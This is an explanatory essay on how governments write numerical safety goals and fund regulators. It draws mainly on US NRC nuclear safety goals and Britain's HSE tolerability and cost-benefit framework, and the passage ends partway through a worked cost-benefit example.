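# Writing safety goals for powerful technologies and funding the bodies that must meet them

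## What a safety goal is and how it connects to a regulator's budget

A safety goal is a government's written statement of how safe a technology should be. Governments have written such goals for nuclear power, aviation, chemical plants and biotechnology, and they pay public agencies to check whether companies meet them. An oversight body is an agency that sets, checks or enforces safety requirements, and a regulator is an oversight body that can enforce them. Legislatures often decide a goal's wording and the agency's budget separately, sometimes decades apart, although neither is much use without the other. Governments now have to make both decisions for artificial intelligence (AI), and most of the relevant experience comes from the older technologies.

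### How safe is safe enough?

Any regulator that lets a reactor or a chemical plant operate accepts some chance of a fatal accident, because no such plant is free of risk. People in the field sum up the question of how large a chance to accept as "how safe is safe enough?"

Statutes tend to express the required level of safety in a phrase. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 authorises the nuclear regulator, today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to make the rules needed for reactors to "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection. It left the agency to give the words a practical meaning, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The agency treats the phrase as equivalent to "no undue risk" and presumes that a plant which complies with its regulations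 provides adequate protection. A plant manager can follow the regulations, but this approach doesn't help anyone judge whether they are strict enough, since the only test available is whether they provide adequate protection.

The NRC's commissioners decided in 1990 that adequate protection is a case-by-case finding about a particular plant on a particular site, and that it needs no general definition. Another argument for leaving the phrase open is that the agency can order extra measures against an unforeseen hazard without waiting for a new rule. In a staff paper, however, the NRC (1999) noted that several stakeholders were still calling for a definition. Their concern was justified, because two competent engineers can honestly disagree about whether the same plant's protection is adequate, and an outsider cannot tell which of them is right.

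### Goals and limits

A goal is what a regulator aims at, and a limit is a level of risk that a company may not exceed. British rules on workplace chemicals once used both, according to *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how it makes decisions. The most dangerous substances had a maximum exposure limit. Employers could never exceed it, and they also had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. Substances with a known safe threshold had an exposure standard, which worked more like a goal because an employer whose readings rose above it had to bring them back down as soon as was reasonably practicable.

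The difference between a limit and a goal matters most when somebody fails to meet one. Breaking a limit is an offence or a reason to shut the plant, so the regulator needs evidence about each site that would stand up in court. Missing a goal calls for an explanation and a plan, and the regulator can judge progress across a whole industry. Many systems combine a limit with a more demanding goal, and Britain's tolerability framework adds a cost test for risks that fall between the two.

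### Risk to one person and risk to a population

Individual risk is the yearly chance that the technology kills or harms one person. The figure depends on which person the analyst chooses. The NRC, in its glossary of risk terms, calculates the risk to an average individual near a reactor by dividing the expected number of deaths per year within a mile of the site boundary by the number of residents in that area. HSE more often uses a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives beside the plant. An average over a large area can be low even when a few households next to the site face most of the risk.

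Societal risk is the risk to the population as a whole, including how likely accidents of different sizes are. Suppose two chemical plants each expose every neighbour to a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death, so individual risk is the same at both. On average, a plant with 10 neighbours would cause about one death every 100,000 years, while a plant with 10,000 would cause about one every century.

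Even that average doesn't distinguish one death a year from a disaster that kills a hundred people once a century. Analysts separate the two cases with an F-N curve, a graph that shows how often they expect accidents that kill N or more people, for each value of N. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* calls it the standard way to quantify societal risk. HSE is lukewarm about the method, which it has found helpful "in the absence of much else", but holds that large accidents need separate treatment. After a railway disaster, the public may refuse to accept a risk that was low for each passenger.

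### Outcomes and procedures

The goals described so far are outcome goals, which describe a result, usually in deaths per year. An outcome goal does not need an exact figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that publishes nuclear safety standards, gives an example in *Hierarchical Structure of Safety Goals for Nuclear Installations* (2019). Some IAEA member states require that the risk from nuclear power be low compared with that from other viable ways of generating electricity.

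A procedural goal describes steps a company must take, such as assessing its hazards, keeping records or obtaining a licence. HSE's nearest equivalent is "process" regulation.

An outcome goal leaves the company free to find the cheapest way to reach it, but nobody can check whether a plant meets a one-in-a-million target by waiting for accidents, so the regulator has to rely on a calculation. When the goal is a procedure, an inspector can see directly whether the company has carried it out. But the inspector can't see how much safer the procedure has made anyone, and a company may complete every step and still run a dangerous plant.

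The choice also affects the budget. When HSE needs specific or prescriptive legislation, it generally treats process rules as a last resort because they "tend to be resource intensive". It ranks these rules by stringency, from requiring a company to notify the regulator of a hazard, to requiring a safety case (a documented argument that the company has the risks under control), to requiring a licence with specific conditions. Costs would probably rise in the same order, because a clerk can file a notification, but a safety case needs an expert reader, and licence conditions need inspectors for as long as the plant runs. Outcome goals save some of this work but require different specialists, who can judge whether a risk calculation is sound.

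### Calculating a risk that nobody can observe

The NRC defines risk as the combined answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. A probabilistic risk assessment gives numerical answers to these questions. It calculates how likely accidents are from the chances of the smaller failures that lead to them. The method is possible because those failures are common enough to count.

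Take an invented chemical store that has to stay cold, because its contents give off a poisonous gas when they warm up. Mains power fails about once in ten years, and the backup generator fails to start about once in every 100 attempts. The first step gives the chance of losing all cooling:

1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

Whether anybody dies then depends on the wind and on how quickly people get away. Suppose that one such accident in 20 kills the nearest neighbour. The second step gives that neighbour's individual risk:

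1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000 per year

If the government's goal is one in 100,000, the store's risk is five times too high. The owner buys a second generator. If the two fail independently, both will fail only once in 10,000 attempts. The neighbour's risk then drops to one in 2,000,000, which is 20 times lower than the goal.

But suppose that half of all generator failures come from contaminated fuel, and that both generators draw on the same tank. Bad fuel then stops both about once in 200 attempts. The neighbour's risk is about one in 40,000, and the store still misses the goal. The two answers differ by a factor of 50 solely because of the assumption about shared fuel.

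Real assessments contain thousands of such assumptions. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety warned that data vary and may not apply to the plant in question, that analysts don't fully understand some of the physics, and that every analysis is bound to be incomplete. If a store floods every 50 years and the model omits floods, for example, the model will understate the store's risk. Because of these limits, the NRC endorses only "risk-informed" decisions, which weigh the calculated number along with other engineering evidence, and not "risk-based" ones, which rest on the number alone.

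### Where a government writes the goal

A goal can sit in a statute, a regulation, a policy statement or technical guidance, and its legal force depends heavily on which.

A statute binds everyone it covers, and only the legislature can change it. Regulations come next. In the United States, agencies issue them under authority delegated by Congress, and they have legal effect (Congressional Research Service, 2021). But the procedure is slower, because the agency has to publish a draft and take public comments.

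A policy statement is an agency's announcement of how it means to use its powers. It is quicker to issue than a regulation and, according to the Congressional Research Service in 2016, not legally binding. The NRC's 1986 safety goals are in a policy statement, so a plant that misses them has not broken the law. Agency staff can still use such a statement to judge whether the regulations are good enough. Critics complain that agencies sometimes use policy statements to change the law without following the procedure for making regulations, and when someone sues, the case often depends on whether the "policy statement" was really a regulation.

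Technical guidance sets out methods that the agency regards as good practice. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance* lists it, like policy statements, as not binding on the public. British guidance isn't compulsory either, but HSE tells companies that following it will normally be enough to comply with the law. Britain also has an intermediate form, the Approved Code of Practice. A company may depart from the code, but if HSE prosecutes it for a breach of safety law, the company must show the court that it complied with the law in some other way.

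The law usually states the broad aim, while the numbers that define it often appear in documents with much less legal force. This makes the numbers easier to correct as knowledge improves, but also easier to abandon. Regulations can change too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described as possibly its most consequential in a generation. The same month, the agency was also proposing to drop a principle that had kept down Americans' radiation exposure for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

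### From the goal to the budget

To apply a safety goal to a company, somebody first derives targets from the goal. The company then produces evidence that it meets the targets, and the regulator checks that evidence. The regulator needs money to pay the staff who do the checking.

The IAEA describes the first stage as a hierarchy. The government decides what risk is acceptable, and the regulator and the companies work out increasingly technical goals from that, down to figures such as the maximum temperature of the metal around reactor fuel. A subsidiary target is a more easily measured number that stands in for the goal in daily decisions.

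For the chemical store, the goal is a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000 for the nearest neighbour. One loss of cooling in 20 is fatal, so the store may lose its cooling no more than once in 5,000 years. The mains fail once in ten years, so the backup system may fail no more than once in 500 attempts, which is a limit an inspector can use.

Showing that a store meets the target is harder than setting the target. To be 95 percent confident of a failure rate below one in 500, an owner would need about 1,500 consecutive test starts without a failure, which would take 29 years at one test a week. If the country has 40 such stores with similar equipment, their owners can pool their records and reach that number in about nine months. Pooling is valid only if the equipment is similar and the owners keep their logs honestly, and someone other than the owners has to verify both.

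If checking each store takes ten working days a year, to read the logs, watch a test and trace the fuel supply, forty stores would need 400 days, or two full-time inspectors. The regulator would also need an analyst to review the risk calculations and a lawyer to handle enforcement. At $150,000 per person per year with overheads, checking the goal with these four staff would cost $600,000 a year.

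Now suppose the legislature adopts the goal but gives the agency only $150,000. The agency's single employee has five days per store, enough to read the paperwork but not to visit every site and trace the pipes. Every owner has installed a second generator and submits a calculation that puts the risk at one in 2,000,000. At some stores, both generators share a tank and the true risk is one in 40,000. The owners test each generator separately, so the logs do not show the problem, and the agency reports that every store meets the goal.

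Suppose instead that it approves the full $600,000 under a law that requires only "adequate protection". The inspectors visit every store and find the shared tanks. One inspector orders an owner to install a second tank, while another allows an identical arrangement. The first owner appeals, and the agency has no standard it can use to defend the order. HSE notes that frequent inspections of a critical component may reduce the uncertainty about whether it will fail, but they don't make failure less likely unless someone acts on what they find.

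The second agency is still the better of the two, since its staff will at least catch defects that everyone agrees are dangerous. At budget time, it can tell the finance ministry how many visits its inspectors made, but without a goal it has no way to show that half as many would be too few. An agency with a goal and a risk calculation can send its inspectors where they matter most, as the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* (2024) describes for reactors, and can work out what it would have to stop checking if it lost half of them.

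## From a general goal to measurable targets in US nuclear regulation

The NRC wrote its two safety goals between 1979 and 1986, each one sentence long. One is about the risk to people who live near a nuclear plant, and the other is about the risk to society. An engineer can't use either goal to decide whether a plant needs another pump, so the agency and its advisers derived numerical targets from them, first for deaths and then for the accidents that might cause deaths.

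### Three Mile Island and the first proposals

For about two decades, US regulators licensed reactors without estimating the risk they were accepting. They imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and required enough barriers to protect the public. According to the NRC's 2025 history, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of the usual type of US reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

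As early as 1976, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of independent experts, suggested to Congress that a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission and a special NRC inquiry both told the agency to explain its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC promised a policy statement, which would also deal with the balance between safety and cost.

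The advisory committee sent the NRC a trial proposal in October 1980. It paired each goal with a looser limit that no plant could exceed. For delayed cancer deaths, the goal was fewer than two per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and the limit was 10. A large reactor generates a little less electricity than that in a year. Pollution from a coal plant generating 10 billion kilowatt-hours would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people.

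The committee also gave extra weight to disasters, using a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If this is applied as an exponent, one accident with 100 early deaths counts as about 250 deaths, while 100 accidents with one early death each count as 100. Plants that already met the goals would have to make further improvements that cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted.

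In 1981 the industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, proposed the same target as the committee for a badly damaged core, 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, with the number of reactors the association expected, an accident like Three Mile Island would happen once every several decades. The association argued that this would spare people near the plants repeated alarms and limit the economic losses. The number later became the NRC's most widely used target, and it partly reflected a judgement about how often the country could tolerate such an accident.

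### The two-year trial

The Commission, the small group of appointees who head the NRC, published draft goals in 1982 and a revised version in March 1983, which it tried out for two years. During the trial, staff could not use the goals to license a plant, and nobody could litigate them in NRC hearings. The 1983 version included the core-melt target of 1 in 10,000 per year. It also valued each person-rem of radiation averted at $1,000. A person-rem measures collective dose, so if 1,000 people receive one rem each, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem. The Commission had removed the draft's phrase about keeping society's risk as low as reasonably achievable.

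To test the goals, staff reviewed a few earlier decisions and found that the goals would not have changed most of them. But this result depended on how staff applied the goals, how they treated uncertainty and what else they considered. That left so much room for judgement that the exercise could hardly have shown the goals were wrong.

The trial was better at exposing faults in the drafting. The cancer target, for example, averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. This made the target easier to meet, because people much closer to the plant would receive most of the significant exposure. The Commission cut the distance to 10 miles.

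NRC staff did not want the final policy to state the numerical health targets separately. The advisory committee objected, and the Commission kept the separate statements. It removed the core-melt target and the $1,000 figure, and wrote instead that it would seek "reasonable assurance" that no severe core-damage accident would happen at a US plant.

### The 1986 goals and their numbers

The Commission issued the policy statement in August 1986. Under its goals, individuals should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plant operation. The risk to society should be "comparable to or less than" that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

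The Commission then set two health objectives, which it uses to judge whether plants achieve the goals:

- **Prompt death.** For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
- **Cancer.** For people within 10 miles of the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

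The Commission thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have "no special concern." It added that a plant exceeding 0.1 percent would not necessarily pose a significant additional risk.

To turn the percentages into frequencies, an analyst starts with the background risk. An American's chance of dying in an accident is roughly 5 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of dying of cancer is roughly 2 in 1,000. The health objectives allow one-thousandth of each:

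5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000 per year for prompt death

2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2/1,000,000 per year for cancer

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey of practice in OECD and other countries, gives the same two figures for how the objectives are usually interpreted.

Suppose 10,000 people live within a mile of a plant. About five of them die in ordinary accidents each year, and a plant that just met the prompt-death objective would add one death every 200 years on average. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles, about 200 of them die of cancer each year. The plant could add one cancer death every five years on average and still meet the cancer objective.

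The cancer objective is supposed to represent the risk to society, but in 1985 the advisory committee pointed out that it was another measure of individual risk, because it did not depend on how many people a plant affected. William Travers, then the NRC's most senior staff official, conceded in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000) that the objectives do not directly consider overall societal risk. He still recommended keeping them as they were, because the qualitative goals also compare reactor risks with other risks.

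### Core damage and early release

A risk assessment for a reactor has up to three levels. Level 1 calculates how often accidents damage the core. Level 2 calculates how often radioactive material then escapes from the containment, the strong building around the reactor. Level 3 calculates the harm to people outside, which depends on the weather, where people live and how fast they leave.

Analysts can compare only Level 3 results directly with the health objectives. But Level 3 is also the most uncertain level, and its results depend partly on the wind, which a plant's owner cannot control. The NRC therefore uses subsidiary targets that analysts can check at Levels 1 and 2.

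The core-damage target is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Nearly all the radioactive material in a running reactor is in the fuel, and a large amount can escape only if the fuel is damaged. But core damage doesn't always lead to a large release. At Three Mile Island the containment held, and very little escaped.

For that reason the NRC has another target, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, for a large early release. This is a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to evacuate, so that some of them could receive a fatal dose. A plant that exactly meets the core-damage target will also meet this one if no more than one core-damage accident in ten leads to such a release:

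1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year

NRC staff chose 1 in 100,000 in 1997 because existing risk assessments suggested that plants needed that value to meet the prompt-death objective. The implied link is easy to work out. If a large early release gives the average person within a mile a one-in-20 chance of dying, the result is exactly the prompt-death objective:

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 5/10,000,000 per year

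Core damage is similarly a proxy for the cancer objective. If the chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000, the plant exceeds the objective's limit of 2 in a million only if an accident would give the average resident within 10 miles more than a 1-in-50 chance of fatal cancer.

Even the core-damage target is too low for anyone to confirm by experience. Since 1979, the United States has operated roughly 100 power reactors, for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years, without another core-melt accident. By the same statistical rule that applied to the generators in the chemical store, this record shows with 95 percent confidence only that the average frequency is below about 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year. The claim that US plants do better than 1 in 10,000 rests on calculation.

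### What makes a good subsidiary target

In 1987 the advisory committee proposed arranging the goals as a hierarchy, with the qualitative goals at the top, then the health objectives, then targets for releases, and at the bottom targets for the plant itself. The Commission later told its staff to keep the committee's tests in mind when they wrote the lower levels. A subsidiary target should:

- be consistent with the level above it
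- not be so strict that it amounts to a new policy
- be simpler than the level above it
- give staff a basis for ensuring that plants meet the safety goals
- apply broadly, whatever the plant
- make sense to the public
- fit the way analysts already carry out risk assessments

The core-damage target is simple and consistent with existing practice, but it only partly passes the strictness test. Travers thought that for most plants it could be more restrictive than the health objectives. When the NRC considered promoting it to a fundamental goal, industry representatives at a 1999 workshop complained that this would create a much more conservative goal. The staff's compromise was to promote the general aim of preventing core damage and leave the number as a subsidiary target.

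The target also does not suit every kind of reactor, because "core damage" has no clear meaning in a design whose fuel is already liquid. The Commission accepted in 1990 that different classes of reactor might need different subsidiary targets. Industry guidance from 2019, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, compares newer designs with the 5-in-10-million and 2-in-a-million figures instead.

The NRC has refused to make the health objectives themselves binding on those designs. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how the NRC considered writing them into Part 53, the new licensing rules for advanced reactors. Industry groups objected that this would be inflexible and that existing dose limits were enough. The Commission agreed that the requirement could be too rigid, and proposed that each applicant choose its own measure of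 overall risk and defend it. This suits unusual designs, but NRC reviewers must then judge the applicant's measure as well as the result.

### The search for a "large release"

The worst failure in the hierarchy was a target the Commission had suggested. Its 1986 statement included a guideline that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but the Commission left its staff to decide what counted as large.

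In 1989 the staff proposed calling a release large if it could kill somebody outside the site soon afterwards. This depended on who lived nearby, and the Commission wanted a definition that described the release alone. The staff then tried to work out how much radioactivity could cause at least one prompt death at a representative site. By 1993 they had concluded that no definition would work, because with a limit of one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

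If every large release killed everybody within a mile, each neighbour's risk would be one in a million, only twice the prompt-death objective. But the staff's definition also covered releases that might kill a single person. If a release killed one neighbour in 1,000, the risk to each would be one in a billion, 500 times lower than the objective requires.

The advisory committee agreed that the work should stop. It reasoned that a definition would either replace the existing goals or, if it matched them, add nothing. The Commission ended the effort in June 1993.

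Two years later, the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, revived the idea in a more workable form. Its guide defined a large *early* release by the size of the hole in the containment and by its timing. NRC staff adopted the idea with their own wording, and at a frequency ten times higher than the old guideline. Tying the target to evacuation made it consistent with the prompt-death objective. The drawback is that a very large release doesn't count towards the target if it happens after people living nearby have left, even if they can never go home.

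### How the NRC uses the goals

In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to judge regulations, not to decide whether to license a particular plant. The goals are therefore indirectly connected to adequate protection, which the NRC presumes at any plant that follows its regulations. The advisory committee thought the goals should test the regulations behind that presumption. If plants that obeyed every rule still missed the goals as a group, the rules would be too weak.

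The same test can also suggest that rules are too strict. By 1990 the Commission had looked at a sample of risk assessments and found that the plants did better than the health objectives required. It acknowledged that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". It also told staff that the goals define how safe is safe enough, and so how far to go when proposing improvements. At the 1999 workshop, a representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, worried that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted that the risk assessments were valid. Both concerns were reasonable, because an assessment that underestimates risk makes a rule look unnecessary.

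Subsidiary targets do affect individual plants when an owner wants to change a plant's licence. Under guidance its staff drafted in 1997, the NRC expects owners of plants with a risk above 1 in 10,000 for core damage, or above 1 in 100,000 for large early release, to propose only changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same. The NRC had asked owners in 1988 to look for weak points in their plants, and by 1995 most had done so with risk assessments of varying quality, so they already had calculations to use.

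The NRC also uses the goals to help decide which improvements it can order at existing plants, a process called backfitting. In the early 1980s the agency had no central control over such orders, and some were wasteful. Zheng and colleagues mention tests that started emergency diesel generators from cold so often that the generators wore out early. After a court ruling in 1987, the NRC firmly separated changes needed for adequate protection from all others. Plant owners must make the necessary changes whatever the cost. For any other change, the NRC has to show that it would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost.

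Staff use the safety goals to check whether a proposed change would bring a "substantial" increase in safety before they weigh its costs in detail. They calculate how much the change would reduce the frequency of core damage. A reduction of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is clearly substantial. They also pay more attention to a proposal if the containment has more than a one-in-ten chance of failing early after core damage.

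Take an invented plant with a core-damage frequency of 3 in 10,000. A new pump would cut this to 1 in 10,000, so the proposal passes the screen. Suppose that a core-damage accident there would expose the surrounding population to a million person-rem on average. The pump then averts

2/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 200 person-rem per year

or 6,000 person-rem over 30 years. At $1,000 each, the benefit is $6 million, leaving aside discounting and damage to the plant itself. The NRC could justify a pump that cost $4 million but not one that cost $10 million.

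The $1,000 was in 1983 dollars, and the NRC intended later users to adjust it for inflation. The Atomic Industrial Forum had proposed $100, which it equated with $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's figure is about $10 million per life saved.

The screen makes it harder to require improvements at plants that are already fairly safe. If a plant's core-damage frequency is 1 in 20,000, no improvement can reduce it by 1 in 10,000. The case for a smaller reduction depends more on the containment and on managers' judgement.

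After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the NRC justified new requirements in two ways. According to Zheng and colleagues, it ordered US plants to prepare for disasters worse than they were designed for, regardless of cost, because it considered this necessary for adequate protection. It justified stronger vents, which relieve pressure inside a containment during a severe accident, as a substantial improvement worth the money.

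### What the goals leave out

The Commission excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its safety goals in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Records of pump failures help estimate how often pumps will fail by accident, but they are less useful for estimating the risk of sabotage, because a saboteur can wait until the backup pump is under repair. The Commission promised to do everything necessary to keep these risks very low, but it set no numerical target for checking whether it had.

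The targets also leave out the quality of a plant's management. In 1987 the advisory committee called for a target for how well people run a plant, and admitted that developing one would be "a major undertaking". All the commissioners agreed that good operation was vital to safety, but they decided that nobody could quantify it in the same way as the other objectives and told staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

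Yearly averages hide short periods of high risk. The NRC (1998) gave the example of mid-loop operation, when operators lower the water level in the cooling system of a shut-down reactor. Suppose the risk of core damage runs at 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the target rate, for two weeks. Those two weeks add about 1 in 26,000 to the yearly total, so the plant can still meet its target.

The most serious omission is contaminated land. The advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies in its 1980 proposal but could not find a sound basis for a limit. A 1985 staff review recommended that the goals include only the economic value of such losses, because the losses were hard to quantify. The Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986. Four months later, the Commission issued a statement that covered only deaths.

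When NRC staff returned to the problem in 2000, they decided against a numerical goal because their methods for predicting contamination far from a plant were too weak. Travers recommended adding a sentence saying that there should be no adverse impact on the environment. This would have added little, since nobody could have measured a plant against it.

Fukushima was the strongest test of the omission. Zheng and colleagues write that the accident's direct health effects from radiation were limited, while contamination and the long-term relocation of residents did devastating economic and social damage. The prompt-death objective captures little of the harm from such an accident. In 2012 NRC staff gave the Commission options that included exploring a policy statement on property damage, modelled on the safety goals. Most of the advisory committee favoured that option, but three members preferred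 to improve the existing cost-benefit guidance, partly to keep regulation stable. The Commission sided with the three in March 2013, holding that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of health and safety.

The NRC still has no target for how rarely an accident should leave a town uninhabitable for decades. Its staff consider contamination only when they weigh the costs and benefits of a proposed change. The Commission had a defensible reason for not setting a target, because a regulator that treated every dollar of property damage as a safety matter could order almost anything, but losing a town for decades is more than a loss of property.

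### The refusal to revise the statement

By 2000 the statement no longer matched the staff's daily practice. It gave no number for core damage or early release, yet it still contained the large-release guideline that the NRC had stopped trying to define in 1993. The Commission approved a staff plan to correct this, and Travers expected the work to take less than one person's working year. The resulting draft, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), reached the commissioners in January 2001.

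In April they refused to issue it. They wanted staff to concentrate on the agency's new risk-informed projects and to consult them about a more significant revision once those projects had made progress. There was little pressure to act sooner, as the 1999 workshop had shown no strong support for a revision. As of August 2025, the 1986 text had not been revised. The numerical targets may come to matter more, because the reactor rules that the NRC has proposed under a 2025 presidential order would make greater use of "risk-informed approaches", according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

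### Targets in other countries

Gordon and colleagues found that many countries have numerical targets like the American ones, though often stricter. This selection from their survey gives frequencies per reactor-year:

| Country | Core damage | Release of radioactive material |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (large early release) |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 (100 terabecquerels of caesium-137) |
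| South Korea | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | 1 in 1,000,000 (100 terabecquerels of caesium-137) |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 (100 terabecquerels of caesium-137) |
| Netherlands | 1 in 1,000,000 | New plants must practically eliminate large early releases |
| Germany | No number from the regulator | No number from the regulator |

The figures are only roughly comparable. France, for example, sets a figure of 1 in 100,000 for new plants when the calculation includes hazards such as earthquakes, but 1 in 1,000,000 when it covers only failures that start inside the plant. The figures also differ in legal force, since the Dutch core-damage figure is a limit and the American one is an objective.

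Several countries expect new plants to be safer than old ones. The NRC could have done the same in 1990, when US industry volunteered to design new reactors for a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000. The Commission applauded the commitment but declined to base new requirements on it.

Japan, South Korea and Finland avoid the problem that caused the NRC's large-release guideline to fail by specifying an amount of caesium-137, a radioactive substance with a half-life of about 30 years that can keep people away from their land for decades. Canada's definition for new plants also counts any release that would force people to relocate for a long time, which makes the purpose explicit. These targets don't match a health objective, and they don't need to, because they measure a different kind of harm.

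The Netherlands also has a true limit on societal risk, which the American objectives lack. For accidents with more than 10 deaths, the yearly chance of an accident that kills *n* people off site must stay below 1 in 1,000 divided by *n* squared. The limit is therefore 1 in 10 million for an accident that kills 100 people, and 100 times lower for one that kills 1,000.

Most countries, including the United States, apply their targets to one reactor at a time, but at Fukushima three reactors on the same site melted down. Gordon and colleagues report growing interest in targets for whole sites, and Britain already calculates some of its risk targets that way.

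In Japan, the main problem is that the core-damage target may be too easy to meet. Utilities there calculate frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, so a target of 1 in 10,000 would give them no reason to improve. Zheng and colleagues fear that it would revive the "safety myth", the pre-Fukushima belief that a plant that complied with the rules was safe. But if the target were much stricter, utilities might adjust their calculations to meet it.

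They propose that the regulator set health objectives as a ceiling and that each utility choose a core-damage target below its own current estimate. Every ten years the utility would recalculate its risk, set a lower target and commit to physical improvements. Without the physical improvements, a utility could meet its target just by changing its assumptions. Somebody also has to check the estimates. Some estimates of the yearly frequency of core damage from individual hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis are as low as 1 in 10 billion, which is hard to accept on trust even after Japan's stricter rules. The Japanese regulator currently comments on the utilities' risk assessments but doesn't rigorously verify them, and the country has few specialists who could do so.

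## Adding a cost test to a safety limit

Once a plant meets a fixed target, its owner has no further reason to make it safer. Britain therefore combines a limit with a duty to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. HSE calls this the tolerability of risk framework.

The framework grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. Some experts believed that most people could not grasp such figures, or that discussing them publicly would only provoke objections. HSE followed his recommendation in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992 after public comments and an inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley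 Point in Somerset.

HSE distinguishes between accepting a risk, which means being content to leave it as it is, and tolerating it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it to get a benefit, such as electricity, and expect somebody to keep it under control and reduce it where possible.

### The three regions and their numbers

The framework's top region is the unacceptable region. HSE rules out activities there whatever their benefits, with rare exceptions, and an operator who cannot reduce the risk has to stop, even if that means going out of business. In the tolerable region below it, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The legal duty still applies in the broadly acceptable region at the bottom, but HSE does not usually press for further action.

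The limit and the cost test each make up for a weakness in the other. HSE explained in 2001 that a limit gives everybody the same minimum protection, but a regulator that relied on limits alone could impose huge costs for little benefit. Comparing costs and benefits avoids that waste but sets no upper bound on risk, so it could leave a few people facing a very high risk because removing it was expensive.

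The boundary between unacceptable and tolerable is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers. HSE based this figure on existing jobs, where it was roughly the highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, including coal-face miners, roofers and offshore oil workers. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks. The risks that workers ran are fairly weak evidence of what they find tolerable, since a miner, for example, may have had little choice of jobs.

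HSE judged that the limit for members of the public should be at least ten times stricter, or 1 in 10,000. It noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million. This is about the risk of electrocution at home, and HSE thought it too low to change how anyone behaves.

Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations. Barnes also proposed an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant, which HSE declined to make a regulatory standard. An operator could lower that average by counting more staff who never work with radiation.

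HSE admits that the upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999–2000 the death rate among workers was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, though some jobs in those industries were more dangerous than average. Most British decisions about risk therefore depend on what "reasonably practicable" means.

### Gross disproportion

The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner can refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less when the risk is greater.

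This is stricter than the NRC's cost-benefit test for safety upgrades, because the owner may have to pay several times what a measure is worth.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. At HSE's 2003 values, which put each death at £1,336,800, the casualties come to about £37.1 million. The plant will run for another 25 years, so the benefit of eliminating the explosion is

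£37.1 million × 1/100,000 × 25 = about £9,300

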